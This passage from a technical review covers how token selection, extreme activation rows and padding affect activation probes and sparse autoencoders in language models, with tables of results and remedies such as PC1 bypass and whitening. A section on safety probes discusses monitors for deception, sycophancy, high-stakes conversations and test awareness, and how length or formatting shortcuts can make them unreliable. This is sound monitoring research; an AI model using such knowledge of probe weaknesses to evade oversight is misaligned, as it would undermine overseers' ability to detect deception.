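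None of these results shows how much length information comes from an extreme row. Models also represent length in other ways, just as they represent position. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports R² values between 0.37 and 1.00 for linear readouts of sequence length from activations. To measure the extreme row's contribution, you could predict text length from the averaged activations, then repeat this with the first row left out of the average. A large drop in accuracy would point to the leak derived above.

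### What is the last token?

The last token of a plain text is usually a punctuation mark, or EOS if the script adds one. A chat prompt usually ends with format tokens that introduce the reply, such as the line break in the earlier Gemma example. A padding error can cause the script to read a different token instead.

The last position of a prompt can still be informative. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) estimated how much each position contributed to a Qwen3 4B model's choice between a short-term and a long-term option. Most of the contribution came from the last 30 to 40 tokens, and the final position mattered most. That is partly expected because the model predicts its answer from the final position, so the result does not show that a probe would work best there.

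Periods can also mislead last-token probes. In LLaMA2-7B, the first period of a text has massive activations. If a text is a single sentence, its last token is also its first period, so the probe would read extreme activations that probably contain little information about the sentence. In a two-sentence text, the final period would have ordinary activations. A dataset that mixes one-sentence and two-sentence texts could therefore give inconsistent results. This is an inference from the earlier measurements, not a published test.

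Last tokens also become less useful in long texts. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) found that the quality of last-token embeddings (vectors that represent a whole text) fell sharply as inputs got longer, while averages over all tokens were more stable.

### Which tokens do safety probes use?

Developers could use probes to monitor a model with little extra compute, because the model computes the activations anyway. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognize conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. They compared six pooling rules on real conversations that differed from the synthetic training data. Learned attention, the mean and a softmax rule, which gives more weight to tokens with high probe scores, worked best. The last token consistently did poorly. The maximum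 did well only on medical data, perhaps because a few specific words reveal the stakes there.

The activations came from before normalization, so any extreme row in the input would have kept its full length. Attention and the mean still gave good results, which suggests that training can work despite such rows, at least in this task.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, studied three behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B and chose different tokens for each. The table gives the best AUROC on data unlike the training set:

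| Behaviour | Tokens the probe reads | Number in one example | Best pooling rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Start of the assistant's reply | 7 of 56 | Mean (0.722) |
| High stakes | All words of the conversation | 24 of 55 | Mean (0.774) |
| Sycophancy | The assistant's reply | 12 of 84 | Last token (0.879) |

For deception, the system prompt was excluded because it told the model to be honest or deceptive, so a probe could have picked up the label from the prompt. For sycophancy, the replies followed a template, and the word that indicated the label came near the end. Averaging mixed this word with many uninformative ones. In one example, the learned attention probe put 38% of its weight on that word.

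In the high-stakes data, Bajwa and Poesio also removed the format tokens, which made up 53% of the tokens in a training example. They reasoned that these tokens were identical in both classes and diluted the average. Constant activations do little harm if they make up the same share of every text, because they shrink the signal and the noise equally, but they matter more when text lengths vary. But activations on markers after the text do vary, so removing them could also discard useful information.

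On one shared test set, Bajwa and Poesio's attention probe scored 0.755, compared with about 0.96 for McKenzie and colleagues. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that their smaller model is the reason. Model size probably explains only a small part of the gap, because the average scores they cite from McKenzie and colleagues are 0.887 for an 8B model and 0.916 for the 70B one. The choice of tokens could have contributed, but the two studies also differ in layer and amount of training data.

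Some papers do not say which tokens they used. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tried to reproduce probes that measure whether a model recognizes a test. The published descriptions did not specify whether to drop BOS and blank tokens before averaging, whether to shorten prompts, which line-break format to use or which layers to include. Noël ran 12 versions that all fit the descriptions. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the scores, more than any other factor and over ten times as much as the model being tested. This figure covers all the choices together, so it does not measure the effect of BOS alone.

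### Can format tokens hold the signal?

Deleting all format and punctuation tokens can remove some of the most informative rows. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, cite evidence from Gurnee and Tegmark that the activation at a period contains summary information about the preceding sentence, beyond what other positions hold. They also cite Geva and colleagues, who found that models gather information about a multi-token name at its last token.

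Chat markers can have a similar role. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained probes for a model's preferences at three positions between the user's message and the reply: the closing marker, the role name and the final line break. In both Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, probes at the three positions gave similar results and pointed in nearly the same direction. For Gemma, the researchers chose the closing marker, where adding the probe's direction to the activations also had the strongest effect on the model's behaviour. This effect is better evidence than probe accuracy alone because it suggests that the model uses the information at that position.

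*Many Are My Names* (2026) cites a similar result for emotion. The position just before the first token of a reply, a line break in Gemma, helps predict the emotion the model goes on to express.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) compared token positions using a different tool, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In most tests, giving it activations from the whole text worked better than giving it those from a single token. The exception was a test in which the other model hides a secret word, where using only the marker that opens the assistant's turn worked noticeably better. On the task of identifying the user's gender, restricting the input to the last ten tokens, which include the turn markers, raised the score from 0.970 to 0.995.

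The best choice can differ even between similar tasks. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) looked for environmental, social and governance topics, and found that the last token worked best for environmental topics, while the maximum worked best for social and governance topics.

### Why did removing PC1 barely change accuracy?

Extreme rows badly distort the usual SAE scores, but their effect on probes was small in the main test by Delisle and Tan. They compared features from standard SAEs with features from SAEs trained on activations with PC1 removed. The tasks were to classify the sentiment of film and Amazon reviews, the topic of news articles and the emotion in short texts. For each task, they picked the 20 features whose firing was most informative about the label and averaged each feature's activation over up to 64 tokens.

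Removing PC1 changed the average accuracy over the four tasks by less than one percentage point in each of the eight models. The largest average gain was 0.95 points, in Pythia 1.4B. Individual results varied more, from a loss of 2.44 points to a gain of 3.13.

Probes have an advantage over SAEs, which have to reconstruct every row, including the extreme ones. A probe only has to separate the labels, so it can ignore a large direction that does not help. Each text also counts only once in the probe's accuracy. The feature selection method probably helped too, because it would not select a feature that fires on the first token of every text and so does not distinguish the labels.

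The choice of tokens affected accuracy much more than removing PC1 did. With standard SAE features, switching from the mean to the last token lowered average accuracy by 8 to 18 points, depending on the model. Removing PC1 had a larger effect on some last-token probes, raising their accuracy from 55.9% to 61.8% in Pythia 160M and from 67.7% to 69.9% in Qwen 2.5 7B, but it changed accuracy by less than one point in the other models.

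These tests mostly don't measure the length leak, because the first row has the same weight in every text with at least 64 tokens, and the leak can only help a probe if length differs between the classes. They also used ordinary texts rather than chats with many format tokens, and did not cover pooling by maximum or learned attention. The results are reassuring for topic and sentiment probes, but less so for a safety probe trained on short prompts of unequal length.

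### Which controls can detect the problem?

A few simple checks can show whether a probe relies on length, position or formatting:

- Train a classifier on length alone. It should receive both $n$ and $1/n$, because the leak from a constant row follows $1/n$. In Noël's tests, length alone scored 0.595 on the data for test awareness and 0.799 on data for refusal of harmful requests.
- Train a classifier on position alone if the examples come from different points in a text. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a stricter version, shuffling the labels among examples at the same position. A probe trained on these labels can learn only how often each position leads to success. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.
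- Match the lengths of the two classes, or compare only texts of similar length.
- Report scores separately for BOS, format tokens, punctuation and words, then retrain the probe without each group. A large drop shows that the group matters, but not whether it holds a shortcut or a real summary of the text.
- Train a classifier on the text itself, without any activations. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) used short strings of characters for this. Noël found that word counts alone separated the two classes of the test-awareness data with an AUROC of 0.993, so a high probe score on that data is weak evidence of test awareness.

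Adding filler to match prompt lengths can introduce a new difference between classes. *Rift* (2026), which studied signs of deception in Qwen2.5 1.5B, put repeated "Note:" tokens in front of the shorter honest prompts. Its measure still separated honest from deceptive prompts in all 20 pairs. But filler at the very start of a sequence would occupy the first position, where the activation row is extreme, so the two classes would start differently. Choosing texts that already have similar lengths avoids this.

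A correlation with length does not prove that a signal measures length. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) examined a score from attention heads that seemed to detect unfair answers, in data where length almost perfectly predicted the label. The researchers predicted that the score would track length. In an experiment designed to separate length from the label, length explained only 1% of the variation in the score, while the score's correlation with the label was 0.69. But whether the answer named a protected group explained the score almost as well as the label did, so the score may reflect mentions of those groups rather than unfairness.

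## Which tokens do researchers drop, and what do the filters miss?

Most large published SAE collections leave out BOS, EOS and padding, and one removes rows with extreme norms instead. These filters work well for some models, but in others the extreme rows that the filters miss still account for most of the variance. An SAE trained without certain rows also reconstructs them badly, so running it on every token later can give misleading scores and disrupt the model.

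### What published collections leave out

The table shows which rows each project left out when training its SAEs:

| SAEs | Model | Rows left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | BOS, EOS, padding |
| Gemma Scope, chat version | Gemma 2 9B | Tokens that open the user's turn |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | BOS, EOS, padding |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | BOS, EOS, padding |
| Qwen Scope | Qwen3 8B and others | Rows with extreme norms, cutoff not stated |
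| OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | GPT-2 | None for the first position, but each row is normalized |
| Delisle and Tan | Ten models | Padding |

A list of three token types can be too short, as the chat version of Gemma Scope shows. Lieberum and colleagues put ordinary documents into Gemma's chat format and trained on every position except the tokens that open the user's turn. They skipped the opening tokens because those have much larger norms and are the same in every document. A filter by token ID cannot single out all of them, because some also occur in normal text.

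For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues largely kept the training method of the first release. They mask padding and the start and end of each sequence when they calculate scores. They fine-tuned some of the SAEs on chats but do not mention turn markers.

Many smaller projects train SAEs with SAELens, an open-source library. The sample training runs in the library's guide, Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, set no token exclusions. When the guide prepares example text for GPT-2, each block of 128 tokens starts with BOS, and EOS separates the documents. GPT-2 uses the same token for both, so filtering by token ID would remove the ordinary separators along with the extreme first row of each block. Downloaded SAEs that were trained with the library come with a configuration file that records their training settings.

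### How well do position and token filters work?

Delisle and Tan compared these filters on up to 128 texts per model, with at most 128 tokens each. They removed the first position, then the tokenizer's special tokens as well, and recalculated PC1 each time. They had already left out padding. The table shows PC1's share of the variance:

| Model | All rows | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
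|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no BOS | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia 160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B, no BOS | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

Dropping the first position works almost perfectly for GPT-2 and for Llama with BOS, because nearly all their extreme rows are at the start. It fails for Llama without BOS, and for Pythia and Qwen, whose tokenizers do not add a BOS by default. Filtering by token ID alone would not help these models either, because their input has no special tokens to remove. GPT-2's input has none either, so the filter would leave its share at 96.7%.

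Repeated tokens at the start of a text could explain part of the failure. In the WikiText data, a section heading begins with two or more equals signs, and Delisle and Tan processed each text entry separately when they trained their SAEs. If they did the same here, many sequences began with the same token twice. Without BOS, the second equals sign can attend only to itself and to an identical token, so it gets the same extreme activation as the first. The earlier test with repeated tokens showed the same effect. A filter that drops only the first position leaves the second extreme activation in the dataset. GPT-2 avoids this because it adds a different position vector to each token.

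Headings probably do not explain everything. In the two-group example from earlier, the ratio of PC1's share to the remaining share is proportional to the number of extreme rows:

$$\frac{\text{extreme rows left}}{\text{extreme rows before}} \approx \frac{w_1'/(1-w_1')}{w_1/(1-w_1)}$$

Here $w_1$ and $w_1'$ are PC1's shares before and after filtering. By this estimate, about 19% of the extreme rows remained in Llama without BOS, compared with 41% in Qwen, 50% in Pythia 1.4B and 61% in Pythia 160M. If the texts were the same, repeated tokens should have left a similar share in all four models, so Qwen and Pythia probably have extreme rows at other tokens too. In a larger sample from Pythia 1.4B, 2.9% of the rows had very large norms, more than the roughly 1.3% of rows that the first position makes up in the filter test.

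### Why did the first-position filter fail in Gemma?

Gemma 2 2B seems to need both filters, probably because of padding. One filter removed index 0 of each sequence, but with left padding, that position often holds a padding token instead of BOS. Delisle and Tan describe right padding for their SAE training data, but the numbers in this test fit left padding better.

The token counts provide a check on this. Adding BOS to 128 texts, each limited to 128 tokens, raised the total by only 78 tokens, from 10,033 to 10,111. The other 50 texts must already have filled the window, so BOS pushed out their last token. If the script padded every text on the left to the full window, BOS was at index 0 only in those 50 texts. Dropping index 0 would then leave 78 of the 128 BOS rows, or 61%, compared with 62% from the formula above.

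With a limit of 512 tokens, adding BOS raised the total token count by 128, so no text filled the window. Left padding would therefore put a pad at index 0 in every text, and dropping that position should change nothing. PC1's share did stay at 70.79%. A filter that used the attention mask to find the first real token would probably have removed every BOS in both tests.

The run without BOS had the lowest PC1 share at the start, but as noted earlier, Gemma 2 works badly that way.

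An ID filter can also remove parts of the text. In Gemma without BOS, removing special tokens still changed PC1's share from 8.69% to 8.72%, so the filter must have removed some tokens. The WikiText version used here contains placeholders for rare words, which Gemma's tokenizer treats as a special token, so these may be what the filter removed. The effect is tiny here, but a count of the removed tokens would reveal such removals.

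### What remains in the published Gemma collections?

Even with BOS, EOS and padding excluded, one direction can still dominate. Delisle and Tan measured total and content FVU for 44 published SAEs, which gives a lower limit for PC1's share. The error along PC1 cannot be negative, so

$$w_1 \ge 1 - \frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}}$$

| Collection and model | Layer | Minimum share for PC1 |
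|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope, Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 2% |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 2B | 12 | 20% |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 9B | 21 | 36% |
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 1B | 7 | 53% |
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 1B | 13 | 55% |
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 1B | 22 | 26% |

The special-token filter works well for Llama but leaves a dominant direction in Gemma 3 1B. For example, a medium-sparsity SAE with about 16,000 features at layer 7 leaves 6.1% of the total variance unexplained, but 13.0% of the content variance. One possible cause is extreme activations at ordinary tokens. Larger Gemma 3 models have massive activations at punctuation and some content words, which a filter on token IDs would not remove. These scores do not show which tokens are responsible, so the activation norms are worth checking directly.

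### Choosing a norm cutoff

A norm filter can catch extreme rows at any token. Qwen Scope does not state its cutoff, so Delisle and Tan tested cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm in the Qwen3 8B base model. They used contexts of 128 tokens and up to 100,000 activations.

| Layer | Cutoff (times the median) | Rows removed | PC1's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | None | 0% | 99.7% |
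| 7 | 5, 10 or 20 | 0.80% | 2.9% |
| 18 | None | 0% | 99.1% |
| 18 | 5, 10 or 20 | 0.82% | 2.5% |
| 30 | None | 0% | 75.0% |
| 30 | 5 or 10 | 0.82% | 7.9% or 8.0% |
| 30 | 20 | 0.00% | 74.9% |

At layers 7 and 18, a wide gap separates the norms of ordinary and extreme rows, so the exact cutoff hardly matters. At layer 30 of 36, the extreme rows mostly have norms between 10 and 20 times the median, and the highest cutoff misses nearly all of them. Plotting the norms at each layer and putting the cutoff in the gap is therefore better than using the same multiple of the median at every layer.

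The share of removed rows is close to one in 128 (0.78%), so most of them are probably at the first position. But dropping only that position could still fail. At layer 7, the remaining outliers would make up about 0.02% of all rows. If they are as extreme as the others, the formula above implies that PC1 would still hold almost 90% of the variance.

How a researcher measures the norm also matters. In a separate experiment on filtered training data, Delisle and Tan first subtracted the mean of all rows, then set the cutoff at ten times the median distance from that mean. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the extreme rows pull the mean about 280 away from the ordinary rows, by the earlier estimate, which makes the ordinary rows look much longer than they are. The cutoff listed for large norms in this model is about 2,850, although ordinary rows are typically only about 65 from their own centre, so a row could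 be more than 40 times as far out as a typical one and still pass the filter. Using the median of the uncentred norms, or recalculating the mean after a first round of filtering, would avoid this.

### What happens at the omitted rows?

Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with and without the extreme rows and then used both kinds to replace a model's activations at every token. The table shows the resulting prediction loss and the content FVU on ordinary rows, averaged over three training runs:

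| Model | Loss, all rows in training | Loss, filtered training | Content FVU on ordinary rows, all rows in training | Content FVU on ordinary rows, filtered training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.11 | 5.32 | 13.6% | 13.4% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 3.20 | 3.50 | 22.9% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.50 | 2.87 | 27.8% | 34.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.04 | 3.77 | 19.8% | 19.5% |

In GPT-2, filtering raised perplexity from about 61 to 204, even though only about 1.4% of the rows are extreme. Total FVU on all tokens reached 3.5, much worse than always guessing the mean. If nearly all of this error comes from the extreme rows, the reconstruction of each extreme row misses by about 5,700, almost twice the row's length.

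The errors are this large because even features that barely match an extreme row fire strongly on it, as described earlier. Filtered training doesn't adjust the features to cancel out on these rows, so their sum can be a very long vector in the wrong direction. Later layers rely on the original vector for their attention sinks, so the error can affect predictions throughout the text.

On ordinary rows, content FVU improved by less than 2% in relative terms in GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma, and got 23% worse in Qwen. The Qwen result is hard to explain. Its mean was badly skewed, but so was the mean for the SAE trained on all rows. A large offset shared by all ordinary rows may be harder to learn without the extreme rows in the data, but nobody has tested this. These results do not support the idea that deleting extreme rows will by itself produce a much better dictionary.

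Most of the damage to the model's predictions should be avoidable. When an SAE replaces the activations in a running model, the original activation should stay in place at every token of a kind that training left out:

$$\tilde{x}_p = \begin{cases} \hat{x}_p & \text{if the training filter would keep row } p \\ x_p & \text{if it would drop row } p \end{cases}$$

Here $\tilde{x}_p$ is the vector that the next layer receives. A damaged BOS activation can affect the average score even when BOS is left out of it, because later tokens can attend to that activation and their predictions count. Lieberum and colleagues mask special tokens when they average their scores, so anyone reproducing their loss measurements also needs to check how the code handles the BOS activation.

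This makes SAEs harder to compare. An SAE that skips the extreme rows keeps their exact activations, while one that covers every token has to reconstruct them from a few features. A fair comparison would pass the same rows through unchanged for both, or report how many rows each SAE skips. Passing an activation through also leaves its contents unexplained, which matters more for a turn marker that summarizes the conversation than for a constant BOS row.

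### When training and evaluation use different tokens

Evaluating a filtered SAE on all tokens can make it look either worse or better than it is. Delisle and Tan measured both cases for Qwen Scope. These are the results for the SAEs with 50 active features, where "filtered" means a cutoff of five times the median:

| Layer | Total FVU, all rows | Total FVU, filtered | Content FVU, all rows | Content FVU, filtered |
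|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 102% | 24.0% | 17,843% | 24.7% |
| 18 | 22.5% | 32.9% | 2,077% | 33.7% |
| 30 | 7.4% | 28.4% | 29.5% | 30.8% |

At layer 7, the SAE does worse than predicting the mean activation when the test includes extreme rows, but it explains about three quarters of the variance on ordinary rows. At layer 18, including the extreme rows lowers total FVU, which makes the SAE look better. The problem is visible in content FVU at both layers. Raising the number of active features from 50 to 100 increases total FVU on all rows at layer 7 from 102% to 110%, so more active features don't necessarily help.

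At layer 30, the SAE reconstructs the extreme rows well, with almost no error along PC1, so its training data probably included them. A missing cutoff above these rows' norms at layer 30, but below their norms at layers 7 and 18, would explain all three results. Qwen Scope's filter may therefore have removed the extreme rows at early and middle layers and kept them near the end.

A mismatch also affects which features look important. When Delisle and Tan trained GPT-2 SAEs without the first position but ranked their features on all positions, 40% of the 50 most important features recurred in another training run. The figure was 70% when they left the first position out of the ranking but not the training. The overlap was probably lower for the filtered SAEs because they still ran on the first position during the ranking, and training had never corrected how their features fire there.

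Feature descriptions can go wrong in the same way. Researchers often use a dashboard that lists the tokens where a feature fires most strongly, and may ask a language model to describe the feature from that list. Suppose the dashboard runs a Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 2B on whole texts, including BOS. The BOS activation vector has such a large norm that even unrelated features can score highly on it. JumpReLU does not limit how many features can fire at once, so BOS could become the top example for many of them. Their descriptions would then mention the beginning of a text, even though the SAE was never trained on BOS and the features may respond to something quite different in ordinary text.

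Gemma Scope's statistics would not show this, because Lieberum and colleagues also masked special tokens when counting how often features fire. Before trusting a description that mentions BOS, it is worth removing the tokens excluded from training and looking at the strongest remaining examples.

Even with matching filters, the average score depends on which positions the test covers. Lieberum and colleagues plotted SAE reconstruction error by position in the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, with special tokens masked. The error started close to zero and rose rapidly over the first few tokens. It then kept rising more slowly through the sequence for SAEs trained on the residual stream, but peaked at around the tenth token for those trained on MLP outputs. A residual-stream SAE would therefore probably have a lower average error on short texts than on long ones.

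## What can be done instead of deleting tokens?

Instead of deleting tokens, researchers can transform the activations, change how an SAE scores its features, record at another point in the model, or use a model with fewer extreme activations. Subtracting the mean works very well against constant dimensions but does almost nothing about extreme rows. The best-tested method for extreme rows is to remove PC1 before training an SAE and add it back afterwards. None of these methods fixes padding errors or removes traces of position.

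### Subtracting the mean

Mean-centering subtracts the dataset's average activation from every row. Simon and colleagues get the same effect without adding computation at run time by setting the SAE's offset $b$ to that average when training starts. A dimension that is always about 1,000 then varies around zero, so it can no longer make a feature's score permanently negative.

Centering cut the share of dead features at the start of training from 83% to near zero in ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% in AlphaFold3. In ESM3, the share stayed near zero throughout training. Without centering, about 75% of the ESM3 features ended up dead, which fell to about 25% with an extra loss meant to revive them. A centered SAE with 2,048 features also captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, compared with 73 for an uncentered SAE with 8,192 features. Centering changed little in GPT-2 and Pythia, which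 have small offsets.

It was not enough for the genomics model Evo1, where 73% of features were still dead at the start and about 58% after training. Four of Evo1's 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance, so features that point in other directions never reach the top $k$. Whitening, described below, solved this.

Centering moves every row by the same amount, so extreme rows remain outliers. In the earlier two-group example, with one extreme row in 128, centering moves the ordinary rows from 0 to −23 and the extreme rows from 3,000 to 2,977. They are still 3,000 apart, so the variance and PC1 stay the same. Delisle and Tan subtracted the mean before training all their standard SAEs, and PC1 still accounted for up to 99.9% of the variance.

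Extreme rows can also put the center in the wrong place. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the earlier estimates (a shift of 280 and a typical spread of 65) give the ordinary rows a severity ratio $\gamma$ of about 4.3. At that ratio, the earlier formula predicts that about 16% of untrained features never score above zero on an ordinary token. By default, Simon and colleagues use the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the rows. They chose it because it worked better than the mean in some models, but it should help here too, since a few distant rows barely move it.

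### Normalizing rows and scoring by direction

Dividing each row by its norm gives all rows equal weight, but it discards the norm, which has to be stored separately to rebuild the original activation.

Delisle and Tan tested one of OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, which use normalized rows. Content FVU was only 1.03 times total FVU on the normalized activations, but 10.9 times total FVU after they converted the same reconstructions back to the original scale. Normalization therefore makes the usual score informative only if researchers calculate it on the normalized activations.

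Training on normalized rows can also make the reconstruction worse. It raised content FVU at the original scale from 32% to 47% in Qwen 2.5 7B, possibly because restoring the norms also scales up the errors. Qwen's extreme rows have norms of about 15,000, so an error of 1% becomes 150, more than twice the typical distance of an ordinary row from its center. Normalization made little difference in GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B and Gemma 2 2B.

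*Size Doesn't Matter* leaves the data alone and changes the score that decides which features fire:

$$s_i(x) = C\,\|x\|^a \cos(x, w_i) + b_i$$

Here $x$ is measured from the SAE's offset, and $C$ and $a$ are learned. Setting $a = 1$ gives the usual inner product, up to a common scale, while setting $a = 0$ means only direction matters. Part of the evidence for using direction comes from a test without an SAE, in which swapping the directions of activations between random pairs of tokens changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping their norms.

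Letting scores depend partly on the norm turned out to be useful. In an early test at layer 27 of Qwen3 8B, a pure cosine score explained less than 1% of the variance, and 97% of features died. Cosines cannot exceed 1, so the features could not add up to activations with a norm of about 400. A fixed scale helped, but 76% of features still died. In the main experiment, at layer 18, the learned exponent on the norm settled at 0.26, so a row with 67 times the norm of another gets scores only about three times as high. When each feature had its own exponent, the average was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

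The new score raised the accuracy of single-feature probes from 67% to 81%. Much of this gain does not depend on blending direction and norm, since a version that kept the norm out of the features and restored it after decoding reached 78% and explained almost the same amount of variance. Applying the cosine score to an SAE already trained with the standard score also improved probing, but not reconstruction.

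The gain was only 3.4 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B, and it disappeared in the deep layers of the Pythia and Falcon models tested. Those models use LayerNorm, which subtracts each vector's average entry before scaling. The researchers suspect that this subtraction lets some information about the norm through, but they have not tested that explanation. The cosine SAEs also lost more accuracy than standard ones when the norms were randomly varied during training.

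One supporting result is hard to interpret. The paper reports that the standard SAE's reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the originals for the quarter of tokens with the largest norms. Errors that large should have pushed the total variance explained far below zero, but it was 77%.

Cosine scoring also leaves the training loss function unchanged. Extreme rows can no longer take up so many features, but their squared errors still count in full.

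### Training around PC1, or excluding its features afterwards

Delisle and Tan propose a method they call PC1 bypass:

1. Compute the mean $\mu$ of the training activations and the direction $v$ of PC1, scaled to length one.
2. For each activation, compute its PC1 coefficient, $c = v \cdot (x - \mu)$.
3. Remove PC1 and train the SAE on the remainder, $r = x - \mu - c\,v$.
4. Add the mean and PC1 back to the output: $\hat{x} = \mu + \text{SAE}(r) + c\,v$.

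The last step matters because many models predict text much worse without PC1. The method requires a new SAE and one extra number per token, and the SAE does not explain what that number means.

For an existing SAE, they suggest leaving PC1-aligned features out of the importance ranking instead. They exclude features whose squared cosine similarity with PC1 is at least 0.01, which removes 0.7% to 3.9% of the active features. The table compares how many of the 50 most important features recur in another training run, and shows how much bypass reduces content FVU and the rise in prediction loss when SAE reconstructions replace the model's activations:

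| Model | Recurring, standard | Recurring, PC1-aligned excluded | Recurring, bypass | Cut in content FVU | Cut in added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73% | 2.2% | 8.3% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4% | 96% | 95.5% | 1.9% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6% | 95% | 99.5% | 33.9% | 43.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 87% | 96% | 93.5% | 1.2% | 4.7% |
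| Gemma 2 9B | 92% | 92% | 94.5% | 0.8% | 2.8% |

In the models with unstable top features, bypass raised recurrence from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It lowered content FVU in all nine models tested, by 33.9% in Qwen and by 0.8% to 5% in the others. The extra PC1 coefficient does not explain Qwen's gain, because Qwen kept 99.4% of the improvement with one fewer feature per token to compensate. Three other models kept 68% to 80%.

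Bypass probably helps Qwen so much because it frees the features that rebuild the extreme rows and removes the shift that those rows cause in the centered ordinary rows. That shift also lies along PC1. The error outside PC1 fell by 88% on Qwen's very long rows and by 15% on the others.

Excluding features after training gives similar recurrence without retraining the SAE, but its reconstruction error stays the same. In small models, the cutoff also removes some features by chance. In Pythia 70M, whose activations have 512 dimensions, about 2.4% of random directions would exceed the cutoff, and the filter removed 3.9% of the features.

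In the earlier test of automated descriptions, bypass had mixed effects on the scores for the top 100 features. It raised them in GPT-2, three Pythia models and Qwen, whichever model wrote the descriptions. In Pythia 1.4B, for example, they rose from 0.55 to 0.73 with one describer and from 0.67 to 0.74 with the other. But scores fell from about 0.83 to 0.74 in Llama 3.1 8B, and slightly in Gemma 2 2B. Many of Llama's standard top features fire almost only at BOS, which may make them easy to describe.

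The earlier test of switching between "is" and "are" gives better evidence that the new rankings find useful features. The table shows the success rate, with the rate after doubling the change to the features in parentheses:

| Model | Standard | PC1-aligned excluded | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% (0%) | 9% (49%) | 7% (49%) |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0% (0%) | 32% (73%) | 38% (72%) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% (1%) | 4% (47%) | 2% (30%) |
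| Gemma 2 2B | 65% (79%) | 65% (79%) | 64% (78%) |

The simpler method does about as well as bypass, and better in Qwen. In a harder task, where the edit had to change which person's name completes a sentence, every method succeeded less than 4% of the time in every model tested except GPT-2, where success reached 10% to 12%.

The improvement was larger for crosscoders, which learn a shared dictionary for two sets of activations. Bypassing PC1 raised the recurrence of their top features from 2–4% to 83–93%, and content FVU fell from 37% to 28% when both sets were identical. Bypassing a random direction did not help, so the gain comes from PC1 specifically.

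Bypass is unnecessary where PC1 is weak. At the last layer of Pythia 1.4B, where PC1 accounts for only 11% of the variance, 96% of the top features recurred without bypass and 92% with it. Removing more directions does not seem to help much. In Pythia 160M, recurrence was 86% after removing one component and between 74% and 90% after removing 2 to 50.

### Whitening

Whitening rescales every principal component so that all of them have similar variance. If component $i$ has direction $v_i$ and variance $\lambda_i$, the new coordinate is

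$$y_i = \frac{v_i \cdot (x - \mu)}{\sqrt{\lambda_i + \varepsilon}}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents components with almost no variance from becoming too large. After training, the researcher reverses the scaling. In Evo1 and the other layers where variance was concentrated in a few directions, Simon and colleagues found that whitening eliminated dead features.

Delisle and Tan compared whitening with PC1 bypass, using 64 numbers per token for each method (63 features and the PC1 coefficient for bypass):

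| Model | Content FVU, standard | Content FVU, bypass | Content FVU, whitening | Total FVU with whitening, relative to standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 13.7% | 13.4% | 13.4% | 1.13 times |
| Pythia 1.4B | 22.1% | 21.9% | 21.8% | 1.05 times |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32.3% | 20.2% | 19.6% | 2.4 times |
| Gemma 2 2B | 19.8% | 19.5% | 20.0% | 1.12 times |

Whitening raises total error because it gives PC1 about the same weight as any other direction during training, so a small error along PC1 becomes large when the scaling is reversed. Bypass avoids this by copying the PC1 coefficient exactly.

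Whitening and bypass probably give similar results in Qwen because $\varepsilon$ is large. Delisle and Tan set it to one ten-thousandth of PC1's variance, which is about 300 times the average variance of Qwen's other components. Whitening therefore divides most of those components by nearly the same number and mainly shrinks PC1. In Gemma 2 2B, $\varepsilon$ is slightly smaller than the average variance of the other components, so whitening changes their relative sizes much more. This may explain why content error did not fall.

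Measures other than total error also matter. Delisle and Tan cite Saraswatula and Klindt, who found that whitening improved probes on SAE features even though reconstruction got worse. Bypass is the safer choice for faithful reconstruction, but whitening makes more sense when a few directions prevent most features from firing.

### Recording after a normalization step

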